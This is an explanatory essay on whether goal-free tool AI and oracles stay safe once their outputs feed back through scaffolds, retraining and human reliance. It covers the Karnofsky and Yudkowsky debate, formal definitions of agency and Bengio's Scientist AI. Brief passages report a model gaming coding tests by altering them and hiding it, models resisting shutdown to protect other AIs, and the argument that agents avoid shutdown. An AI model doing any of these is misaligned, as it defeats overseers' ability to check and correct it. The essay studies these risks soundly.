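# Tool AI in Feedback Loops: Does a System Without Goals Stay Safe?

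## Tool AI, oracles and the claim that they are safe

Tool AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that computes and displays information or plans and leaves every action to people. An agent, by contrast, chooses its outputs for their effects on the world. According to the entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of the early debate took place, the term comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Some researchers feared that a very capable machine would pursue some goal at humanity's expense, and Karnofsky replied that a machine that has no goal and only answers questions could not do that. Others have since made much the same case for forecasting systems and for large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots.

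The argument assumes a single exchange in which a system answers a question and a person decides whether to use the answer. In practice, programs often feed a model's answers back to it, people often change their plans after reading a forecast, and companies often train new models on text that older ones wrote. Even if the argument holds for a single exchange, it may fail once outputs return as inputs.

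### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky published the idea in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the research organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The passage on tools, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts with the example of Google Maps. The software scores routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change a setting to get another. The scores don't depend on whether the driver accepts the route, so nothing in the scoring favours misleading the driver. Karnofsky thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, could and probably would work the same way.

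Karnofsky illustrated the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs. Both first use a fixed body of data D to calculate which action A would make some quantity P largest. The agent then carries out A, while the tool displays A with its likely consequences and some alternatives that also score well. Programmers can choose either second step wherever they can separate calculating from executing, which Karnofsky believed was possible in nearly all software. IBM's quiz program Watson spoke its answers on *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its best candidates with a score beside each. The tool's code calculates P but contains no instruction to make P large, and Karnofsky considered it a category error to describe such a program as wanting something. It might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but it would not be deliberately deceiving the user.

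The fixed data also matter, because a tool that needs more information has to report that and let people decide whether to collect it. Karnofsky was willing to let programmers drop particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable.

The claim that tool AI is safe used "safe" in a limited sense. It goes back to an exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, which Karnofsky continued by email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky agreed that such a machine would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted, including control of the world. But he denied that it would work towards something no user had asked for.

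An oracle is an AI whose only outputs are answers to questions, regardless of how it works internally. Karnofsky had encountered two versions of the idea: a machine with aims of its own that its makers keep in a box, and a machine whose makers have given it the aim of answering helpfully. He insisted that a tool was neither, because it had no motivation at all. One reader objected that only the second version was the standard meaning of "oracle" and that Karnofsky had confused the two. Judged by outward behaviour, a program that prints a plan on request is an oracle whatever its inventor calls it, but Karnofsky was making a further claim about its internal workings.

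### Models, training and deployment

Whether that claim is true of a modern system depends on how the system was made, and its inner workings are set by training rather than written line by line. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. During training, a program computes the loss, a number that measures how bad an output was, on many examples and repeatedly shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

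For a model that gives probabilities, a common loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 80% rain on a day when it rains costs 0.22, and a forecast of 20% costs 1.61. Over n examples, training minimises the average

L(w) = −(1/n) Σ ln p_w(y_i | x_i),

where w stands for the weights, x_i for a question and y_i for its recorded answer. The recorded answers sit in the data before training begins. Nothing the model outputs can alter them, so the loss rewards accuracy and cannot reward influence over the answers.

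Reinforcement learning works differently. The model's outputs are actions, an environment responds to them, and a reward scores the result. Training raises the expected total

J(w) = E_w[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T],

where r_1 to r_T are the rewards at successive steps. The small w beside the E makes the difference. The weights help to determine which situations arise at all, and so training can raise J by favouring outputs that push the environment into a rewarding state.

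Deployment means putting a trained model to use. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* describes the usual arrangement, in which learning stops at deployment and the weights stay fixed. Continual learning, still a research problem when that post appeared, would remove the line between training and use. That line is already blurry, because developers collect data from use and train the next version on it. Training also involves more than prediction. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's international scientific assessment, describes a growing emphasis on post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning. A chatbot that began as a text predictor may therefore have had considerable training on J as well as L before its release.

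### Four claims in one

"Tools are safe because they have no goals" sounds like one claim. It runs together at least four:

1. The model has no goals.
2. The model takes no actions.
3. People decide what to do.
4. Nothing in training rewards effects on the world.

Any one of these can fail while the rest hold. Karnofsky's boxed oracle has goals, though it only answers questions and people choose what to do with the answers. If a program passes a route planner's output straight to a car's steering, no human makes the decision, but the planner still has no goal. A doctor who follows a treatment plan too complicated to check still formally decides, but in practice the plan determines the treatment. A news app may only display headlines and leave every click to the reader, but if a program adjusts it each night towards the headlines that drew the most clicks, its training rewards it for influencing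 what readers do. Scientist AI, a later design for a predictor without goals, relies heavily on ruling out that kind of reward.

The claim about goals is the most disputed. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry separates the drives of evolved creatures, which persist across situations and include self-preservation, from the narrow, short-sighted targets that programmers give to machines. He observes that a language model does nothing until someone asks it a question. That is true of the bare model, but it doesn't settle how the model picks its answer. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a case that fits Boudry's distinction badly. Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values directly or by altering the tests,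 and users reported that it hid some of these shortcuts. Neither the users nor Anthropic had asked for this. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute it to training that rewards undetected cheating. The behaviour shows that a reward can shape a model in ways nobody intended, which counts against assuming that a model trained this way is a docile tool. It is weaker evidence that the model has the kind of persistent drives Boudry describes in evolved creatures.

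Perhaps it does not need a goal. According to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's summary of the book in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares hold that one can reason about advanced AI as though it had desires, even if it has none. Whether the model itself acquires a goal is a separate question from whether the whole system around it behaves as if it had one, and people in this debate often answer one when the other is at issue. If the route planner is connected to a van and a list of addresses, the van will reach the addresses and find a way round a closed road, even though the planner is the same software as before. This is called effective goal pursuit, which means that a whole system reliably moves the world toward some outcome and adjusts when conditions change, whether or not any part of it represents that outcome.

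### "Just more English"

Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky within weeks. His main objection in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) was that "show plans, don't act" specifies nothing and is "just more English". A programmer has to replace the phrase with mathematics, and Yudkowsky expected the dangers to reappear in the mathematics.

Karnofsky sketched the tool in a few lines of pseudocode, and Yudkowsky identified four parts that Karnofsky had named but not explained. The tool needs a model of the user to work out what they want, and a model of the world to predict what each plan would do. It needs a search method, because no computer can check every possible plan. It also needs a way to explain the plan it has found.

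Search is riskier than it sounds. Anyone can compute exactly what a sequence of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, but mathematicians and programmers took decades to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. Finding a shortest solution for each position was still out of reach when Yudkowsky wrote. For open-ended problems, a machine will return a good plan but never the provably best one, and which good plan it returns depends partly on the user's stated wishes and partly on what its search happens to find easily.

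Explaining a recommendation is harder still. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of continuations. If a system explained why a certain stretch of DNA will yield a protein that cures cancer, people might have no means of checking the explanation. A designer might respond by requiring plans that the user can understand, but then the program has to predict what the user will come to believe and choose its words accordingly, which means selecting outputs for their effect on a person. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the machine replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The answer scores very well by the program's criterion because the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. Scoring answers by how good the outcome is,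 instead of how accurate the user's beliefs are, can reward useful falsehoods, and scoring them by the user's happiness favours persuading the user to take drugs.

Stuart Armstrong made the same point in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He expected an effective plan from a very intelligent machine to read like a list of small errands, such as funding a laboratory, writing to a politician and typing certain commands. The reader would depend entirely on a summary to understand the plan. Safety would then depend on the rule for writing good summaries, as it depends on the goal in an agent. People could not choose that rule by comparing summaries, because they would not know what the summaries described.

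Karnofsky answered this in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply. He proposed a program that would compute the best policy for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a perfect agent, then use separate fixed procedures to print the policy and answer questions about its effects. No part of the display would maximise anything. People would read the output, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and carry it out by other means. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own sensory inputs, in internal terms that no one can read, so a simple printing procedure would have nothing intelligible to print. A fixed procedure would also need a way to select which effects are worth reporting. For example, if one plan for rescuing a grandmother from a burning house would destroy her music collection and another would spare it, the procedure would need a way to determine whether to mention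 the music.

The disagreement depends on whether the display step predicts the reader's reaction and chooses its output accordingly. Google Maps draws the same line whoever is looking, and Karnofsky is right that nothing pushes such software towards deception. A machine that explains a novel cancer drug to a layman probably can't work that way. Yudkowsky allowed that a planner might translate its reasoning without calculating what people understand, but thought such a planner would be hard to build. He didn't claim that any particular failure was certain, and in a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* he declined to deny that tools might be somewhat safer than agents. His reply removes the presumption that tools are safe, but it doesn't establish that they are dangerous.

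### Narrow, inspectable tools

Readers who sided with Karnofsky thought his critics were attacking a machine he had not proposed. One commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that the frightening scenarios all assume long chains of inference that no operator can follow, whereas Karnofsky seemed to have in mind something more transparent and much less powerful. Another gave the example of a Bayesian spam filter, which sorts mail faster than any person could. Its thousands of word-weights mean little to a human reader, but its makers know why the method works and what to change when it fails. On this view, most useful tools do one job, and engineers can inspect them.

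This is a good defence of spam filters, but it is doubtful how far it extends. A third commenter noted that nearly every method better than the simple Bayesian one is also harder to interpret. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had the same dispute over the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a given film, while Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good interfaces for finding out.

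Four years later, Karnofsky had largely given up that defence. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he announced that he now took the risk from advanced AI seriously. According to Open Philanthropy's longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, the main reason was that the expert counterarguments he had assumed to exist never turned up. He also had a technical reason, which was that deep learning (the training of large layered networks) and reinforcement learning both seemed to make transparency extremely hard to achieve, and reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

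In the 2011 exchange, Tallinn argued to Karnofsky that an AGI modelled on Google Maps would be either a narrow system, safe only because it falls well below human level at something crucial such as programming, or an oracle in disguise, which seems safe because everyone imagines it working in a narrow domain. Karnofsky said the machine he had in mind need not be narrow, so the argument that tool AI is safe because it is narrow belongs more to his supporters than to him.

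It is also unclear whether software naturally stays in tool form. Yudkowsky gave examples of programs that act without asking, such as an operating system that reallocates memory, a car that adjusts its fuel mixture and a trading program that places orders within microseconds. A systems administrator commenting on Karnofsky's original post said he usually writes a script to answer a question, then lets it act with as little human input as possible once its answers are reliable. By 2023, when Ben West asked in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* who had been right, the debate also included the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that agents will outperform tools and earn more.

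### Feedback loops

The administrator's script starts as a tool and ends up in a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change its later inputs, its training data or its chance of being kept. Six kinds of feedback loop are relevant to different parts of the safety claim.

- Repeated calls: a scaffold, ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly, stores results and carries out actions, makes "the model takes no actions" true only of the model taken by itself, and no person need decide anything between one call and the next.
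- Reactions to predictions: a published forecast of a bank run can help to cause one, so a system that only answers questions may still be acting on the world.
- Selection: when developers keep whichever predictors score best after release, and some score well because their forecasts shaped events, the choice among models rewards effects that no single training run rewarded.
- Retraining: when people or programs choose which of a model's outputs go into the next round of training data, training comes to reward whatever influences the choice.
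- Markets: when automated systems trade with one another or pass their outputs along a chain, prices and profits can settle outcomes that no person decided on.
- Human advice-taking: a person who approves plans without being able to check them keeps the formal decision and loses most of its substance.

None of these loops directly contradicts the claim that the model has no goals. Selection and retraining could eventually make that claim false, because a process that keeps rewarding certain effects may produce a model that aims at them. With scaffolds and markets, the model can stay as goalless as Karnofsky said while the system built around it pursues an outcome.

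## How to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal

To check whether a loop pursues an outcome while the model inside it has no goal, we need a definition of goal pursuit that applies to both. Engineers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several since the 1940s. These definitions mostly give the same answer for people and rocks, but they differ on thermostats and on trained models with fixed weights. Tool AI is usually a model of this kind.

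### Purpose as error correction

One early definition treats purpose as the narrowing of a gap between how things are and some target state. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener came to this idea through an unsuccessful project with the engineer Julian Bigelow during the Second World War. They tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns that would extrapolate from tracking data where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived.

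*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines purpose by what goes into an object and what comes out, ignoring its internal structure. In the paper's strict sense, behaviour is purposeful when the object's remaining distance from a goal controls what it does next. Engineers call this negative feedback, because signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target has a purpose of its own in this sense. A clock does not, because its orderly motion leads to no final condition, and neither does a gun, which can be fired at random as readily as at a target.

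An oracle that answers once and gets no feedback on the result is closer to the gun. If a program reports the result back and asks again, the two together start to resemble the torpedo, even though the oracle itself hasn't changed. A delivery van that finds its way around a closed road also passes the test for pursuing a goal. In both cases the purpose belongs to the whole feedback loop, and someone could remove it by disconnecting a sensor.

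Such a purpose depends on correct wiring. If a torpedo's rudder is wired backwards, the torpedo turns away from the target, registers a larger error and turns away harder. The negative feedback has become positive, and the torpedo has no mechanism to correct it. A later definition of agency uses this kind of reversal as its test.

### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An engineer could in principle trace the currents through its circuits, which Dennett called the physical stance. A programmer could follow the instructions in its program, which he called the design stance. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict by either method. An opponent did better to assume that the computer would make the most rational move, given the goal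 of winning and the information it had. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and he called anything that people can usefully predict this way an intentional system.

Dennett thought it made no difference whether the computer "really" had beliefs and desires, since its opponent would make the same predictions either way. Whether the machine counts as having them depends on the strategy of the person dealing with it. An opponent can treat it as a rational player while a repairman treats it as wiring, and neither is mistaken. Yudkowsky and Soares take the opponent's approach when they say that one can reason about advanced AI as though it had desires.

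This standard is generous because, as *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains, any object qualifies if assuming it is rational helps predict its behavior. A LessWrong post, *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, argues that the stance explains language models better than their code or circuitry does. That may be right, but it leaves open whether the goals belong to the model or to a character in its text. When a model continues a story about a jealous husband, the easiest way to predict its output is to ascribe jealousy, but a different opening would call for different motives.

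### The causal test

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule that determines what it does given what it observes, if its actions had different effects. The definition is meant to exclude objects like a rock that happens to fit a pipe and stops the water as well as a valve would. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm, by contrast, would set a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price.

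Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will choose left.

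A change in behaviour does not show that the mouse is pursuing the cheese, because it might be following the smell out of habit. So the experimenter also stops the mouse's choice from affecting the result, for instance by making the ice carry it to a random side whatever it does. If the mouse's policy still tracks the cheese, it was not tracking the cheese in order to get it. In the formal procedure, an output counts as a decision only if, while it has effects, it responds to changes such as moving the cheese, and it stops responding once it has none.

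Whether a system passes the test can depend on whether we include the process that made it. Suppose someone rebuilds a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone fails. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because it adapts to a changed environment, while the trained policy, with its weights frozen, generally is not. They consider this an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

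If the test counted every design process, a hammer would be part of an agent, because a toolmaker who knew that nails worked differently would have made a different hammer. For safety, it matters more whether the process is still running, because weekly retraining can respond to what happens after delivery and a finished design process cannot.

The test also shows how two parts can steer outcomes together when neither would alone. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each possible action and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's only objective is to predict rewards accurately, and the actor's is to follow the critic's advice. Kenton and colleagues show that if a diagram treats only the critic as an agent, readers would conclude that nothing in the system is trying to influence the world. A coarser diagram that draws the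 pair as one unit shows the incentive to do so. The critic is much like a forecasting tool, and the actor is like a user who always takes its advice.

### A route planner, frozen and retrained

Suppose a depot serves a town by two roads, a bridge that takes 20 minutes and a ring road that takes 30. For each van, a planner displays the name of one road, and the driver takes it. Nine times in ten the planner shows the road it rates as quicker, and one time in ten it shows the other, so the company keeps records on both. The average trip takes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21 minutes.

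Now a fault in the display swaps the two names. Every recommendation has the opposite effect, and the average trip time rises to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 minutes. If the planner's weights are frozen, it keeps selecting the bridge even though most of the vans now take the ring road, so by the causal test it is not an agent.

The company might instead retrain the planner every weekend on that week's records, each of which pairs a recommendation with an arrival time. The first week after the fault is just as slow. In that week's records, vans took 30 minutes when the planner recommended the bridge and 20 when it recommended the ring road, so retraining shifts the weights toward the ring road. On Monday the planner recommends the ring road, the display shows the bridge, and the vans are quick again.

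| | Frozen planner | Planner retrained weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 21 minutes | 21 minutes |
| First week after the swap | 29 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Second week after the swap | 29 minutes | 21 minutes |

The retrained loop also passes the other half of the test, because its adjustments depend on the advice having an effect. If drivers ignored the screen and chose a road by tossing a coin, both recommendations would average 25 minutes, and retraining would have nothing but noise to respond to. On any single day, though, the planner is a fixed function that scores two roads, and it fails the test just as the frozen version does. The goal is in the model if the model passes with its weights fixed. If only the arrangement that includes retraining passes, the goal is in the loop, and inspecting any one week's planner would not reveal it.

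Retraining alone does not produce this result. Suppose the company retrains the planner on data from road sensors, which measure how long each road takes regardless of what the planner displays. After the swap, the sensors still show the bridge as quicker, the planner still selects it, and the vans stay slow. If the bridge became congested, the planner would switch to the ring road, even if every driver ignored the planner. Such a planner keeps its description of the roads up to date without steering anyone towards an arrival time. A designer can therefore retrain a tool often without giving the loop a goal, provided that the training data do not depend on the effects of the tool's outputs.

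That proviso is easy to break by accident. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to make recommendation systems safer by scoring them on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than the clicks they actually get. Earlier work had concluded that this design gives the system no incentive to change people's opinions. But if the company builds the user model from past behaviour, the records already include people's reactions to earlier recommendations. The system's policy then depends on how recommendations change opinions, and by the causal test it is influencing people in a goal-directed way.

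Frozen weights do not guarantee a fixed response either. An experimenter can tell a person about a change, and the same may work on a language model. If a dispatcher types that the display has swapped the names, a capable chatbot will probably switch its recommendation immediately, without retraining. Whether that makes the model an agent depends on what one counts as its policy. The full rule that maps input text to output text has not changed, but the part that applies for the rest of the conversation has. Systems that read reports of their own results can adapt much faster this way than through weekly retraining.

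Whether a system counts as pursuing a goal also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues accept that a variable is a decision or a utility only relative to the other variables in the diagram, and that an agent may appear or disappear when the diagram is made coarser.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces this with a number based on Dennett's idea. A policy is goal-directed towards a utility function U, a rule that scores outcomes, to the extent that assuming the policy optimises U helps predict what it does.

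To make this exact, they have to say what an optimiser of U would do, including a mediocre one. For each average score that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. The resulting set, Π_U, runs from the best possible performers through pure chance to the worst possible. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), named after the standard measure of randomness, compares the most accurate predictor in that set with a blind guess:

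MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | s_D) − ln(1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the real policy, D runs over its choices, s_D is the information available at each choice and n_D is the number of options. In their example, a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best predictor in the set also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each side a probability of 0.5 scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score zero.

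A frozen model can look strongly goal-directed on MEG and still fail the causal test. The frozen planner gets vans onto the quicker road nine times in ten, so its score for quick arrival is 0.37. After the swap it gets them onto the slower road nine times in ten, and the score is still 0.37, because consistent failure is as unlikely by chance as consistent success and gets the same score. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, which would give −0.37 after the swap and return to +0.37 only for the retrained loop. MEG describes behaviour under the conditions observed, and they suggest that measuring it under deliberate interventions might resolve this mismatch.

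Every score depends on the choice of the utility function U and the outcomes it covers. A forecaster whose forecasts nobody reads scores zero for any goal about the weather, since its outputs cannot affect the weather. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for a goal defined over its own actions, because some utility function will always reward exactly those actions. For that reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. An investigator who leaves out the outcome a system is pursuing may get a low score for that system.

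They saw this dependence in a small simulated world with a cliff. When they enlarged the target from one square to several, the best policy's score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to between 17 and 21, because more policies could now succeed by luck. When they had the algorithm search for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed between 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal narrower than the official one predicted its behavior better.

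In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried a measure that is easier to compute. They estimate how much more likely a policy is to have come from optimising a randomly drawn reward than from picking a policy at random. They also trained classifiers on the internal activity of a small language model, Llama 2 7B, and could distinguish versions trained on a few scattered words from versions trained on every word. This second method is relevant to whether the goal is in the model because it examines the model itself, but so far it has detected only a difference in training, which does not establish that the model has a goal.

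### Simple parts and agentic wholes

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, extended the causal definition to whole systems. They say a system has functional agency if it can act toward an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes to maintain its performance. Each ability comes in degrees. They grade a thermostat as able to act but unable to model outcomes or adapt. A language model keeps track of a conversation, associates prompts with responses, and adapts to context without changing its weights. People can imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently, and can revise how they learn.

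The central claim of *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* is that a system can have a high degree of functional agency even though none of its parts does. Tools let a model act and observe the results, stored notes give it a state that lasts beyond one answer, and other agents give it tasks. If one model divides up a job and assigns a piece to another, the pair sets some of its own subgoals, which neither does alone. This is a position paper, and much of its support for the claim comes from analogies with brains, infants and human groups. The actor and critic give a firmer reason to accept the basic point. So does the retrained planner, where the weekly records hold the model of outcomes and the training program does the adapting. Neither example shows how large the effect is.

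Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, apply the word "agent" even to question-answering systems, or oracles. In their view, an oracle that interacts with a persistent world is an agent whose actions are text, though it has fewer ways to act and less control than a robot. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a persistent world as one that keeps evolving, or stays changed, while the system is not observing it. For example, if an oracle advises a hospital on staffing and the hospital follows the advice, the hospital's later questions will reflect the changes it made. Genewein and colleagues add that if the oracle also aims to minimise its future errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable.

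An oracle with frozen weights that receives tomorrow's question without any record of today's answer acts on the hospital it advises only as a textbook does. It would give the same advice even if the advice had the opposite effect. Genewein and colleagues use "agent" in the broad sense common in AI, which covers anything that takes in observations and affects its surroundings. In that sense they are right that text is a kind of action, and the claim that an oracle takes no actions is weaker than it sounds. But it does not follow that the oracle chooses its text for the effects the text will have.

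*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) uses a narrower definition, calling an oracle agentic if it has access to an environment or exercises goal-directed control, such as breaking up a task, checking partial results and deciding when to stop. Both kinds of oracle take a query and return a response, so a user who sees only the query and response can't tell whether a loop is running in between.

### Why thermostats are harmless

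The 1943 definition gives even a thermostat a purpose, which might suggest that these definitions are too broad. The later tests exclude a thermostat on its own, but they include it when it is considered together with its designers, and they count a delivery firm's weekly retraining job as an agent. Passing these tests is not a sign of danger. Kenton and colleagues contrast their minimal notion of an agent with a stronger one from the researcher Richard Ngo, which requires, among other things, self-awareness, planning, large scale and flexibility.

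A thermostat can affect only one quantity, in one way. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett made a related point against Dennett, who was willing to take the intentional stance towards thermostats. An animal seeks food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells, and Bennett doubted that physiology would find anything those movements share apart from the food. A thermostat's behaviour, by contrast, already has a single mechanical explanation, so saying that it wants something adds nothing. Having many ways to reach an outcome also matters in practice, because blocking one achieves little if the system can find twenty others.

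Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes agents from earlier software by whether the system works out its own steps. Software that keeps a group of servers in a required state may run for years without supervision, but a developer wrote its corrective steps in advance. An agent built on a large language model can be given a goal in ordinary language and will work out a course of action that nobody had specified. As an example of how much such agents can already do, Genewein and colleagues cite the conversion of a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

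Planning makes breadth more dangerous because it lets a system take steps that are useful only because of what comes later. Rosenblueth and colleagues ranked purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows a source, a cat runs to where the mouse will be, and someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. The thermostat and the weekly retraining job rank below the cat, and the retraining job responds to a failed recommendation only after a week of late vans. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* finds much better public evidence that AI agents complete bounded tasks than that they manage obligations over weeks or months.

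A system that can plan may also come to resist correction. Genewein and colleagues repeat the standard argument that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because shutdown would keep it from reaching that goal. They add that there are theoretical designs for agents that would accept interruption, but nobody has yet turned these into practical guarantees for the largest models.

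The route planner shows a weak form of resistance that involves no planning. Suppose a supervisor swapped the names deliberately, as a crude way to keep most vans off the bridge because children cross it on their way to school. A week later, retraining has undone the fix and the vans are back on the bridge. Nothing in the planner represents the supervisor or the children, and the records look the same whether the swap was a fault or a correction. The resistance is weak because the loop can only output one of two road names. If the supervisor orders every driver onto the ring road, both recommendations take 30 minutes and retraining has no difference to exploit. The supervisor can also cancel the weekly retraining, which the planner can't prevent by recommending either road.

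## The formal case for a predictor without goals

Yudkowsky complained that nobody had described tool AI in mathematics instead of English. The most complete attempt to do so comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. Bengio's design, Scientist AI, centres on a Predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) announced a formal safety case for the Predictor, titled *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero starts from the rule that training must never reward the Predictor for its effects on the world, then tries to show that training under this rule is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm. LawZero says the argument rests on assumptions and is not an absolute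 guarantee.

### Origins in the 2025 proposal

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argued that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would act only by reporting probabilities. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes the principle behind this design as separating understanding, however deep, from any preference about how the world unfolds.

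In the 2025 proposal, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program trained with the −ln p loss to sort pictures into cats and dogs has no preference between the two answers, but it acquires one if its makers give mistakes about cats double weight. A language model trained only to match human text has no goal either, though a user can write one into its input.

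The main safeguard in the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues was that every well-posed question has exactly one correct probability, given the data and a starting set of beliefs. A Predictor that always returned that probability could not choose an answer for its effects. But real networks only approximate it, and their errors could favour some outcome. The proposal had no equations. The 2026 safety case adds the mathematics, mostly to deal with Predictors that are still imperfect.

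### From text to a guarded answer

The pipeline first relabels the training data. It labels direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as communication acts, which are records that a certain source said a certain thing. For example, it might record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward. That record is true even though the claim is false.

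Ordinary language models learn to continue a text as its writer would, and Bengio thinks this leads them to absorb writers' motives. In a 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he cited models that disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. He found this hard to explain as a strategy for earning reward, but easy to explain as imitation of people. Instead of continuing a text, the Predictor has to explain why someone wrote a given sentence.

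To make it do so, a component called the Explainer proposes causes for each record. If the record is that someone claimed X, one proposed cause must be that X is true, and the Predictor must give that cause a probability. Users can later use the format reserved for facts to ask whether X is true, not just what a person would say. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the verified facts are there mainly to teach this format.

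Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Predictor initially gives the product a 50% probability of being safe, and that the company would make this claim with probability 0.95 if the product were safe and 0.90 if it were not. The claim then raises the probability only to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45) = 51%. If the product also passes an independent test that 90% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones pass, the probability rises to 83%.

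This kind of calculation, applied to all the data at once, gives the Bayesian posterior:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n).

Here x is the context of a question, y is the statement in doubt, D_n is the fixed set of n records, and P_0 is the prior, the beliefs held before seeing any data. The prior favours explanations with short descriptions. Training adjusts the Predictor Q to lower an objective J(Q), which reaches zero only when Q gives the same probability as P_n for every question. Nobody can compute P_n exactly for questions in ordinary language, so Q always approximates it.

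The Predictor only supplies probabilities. A scaffold around it receives the user's request, puts questions to the Predictor and decides what to release. For a harmful event H that the designers have named, the guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer q with the risk of withholding it:

Δ = logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, withhold q),

where c is the situation and logit p means ln(p / (1 − p)). If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% has a Δ of 2.3, while one that raises it from 40% to 50% has a Δ of only 0.4. The measure is therefore far more sensitive to rare disasters than to harms that are already likely.

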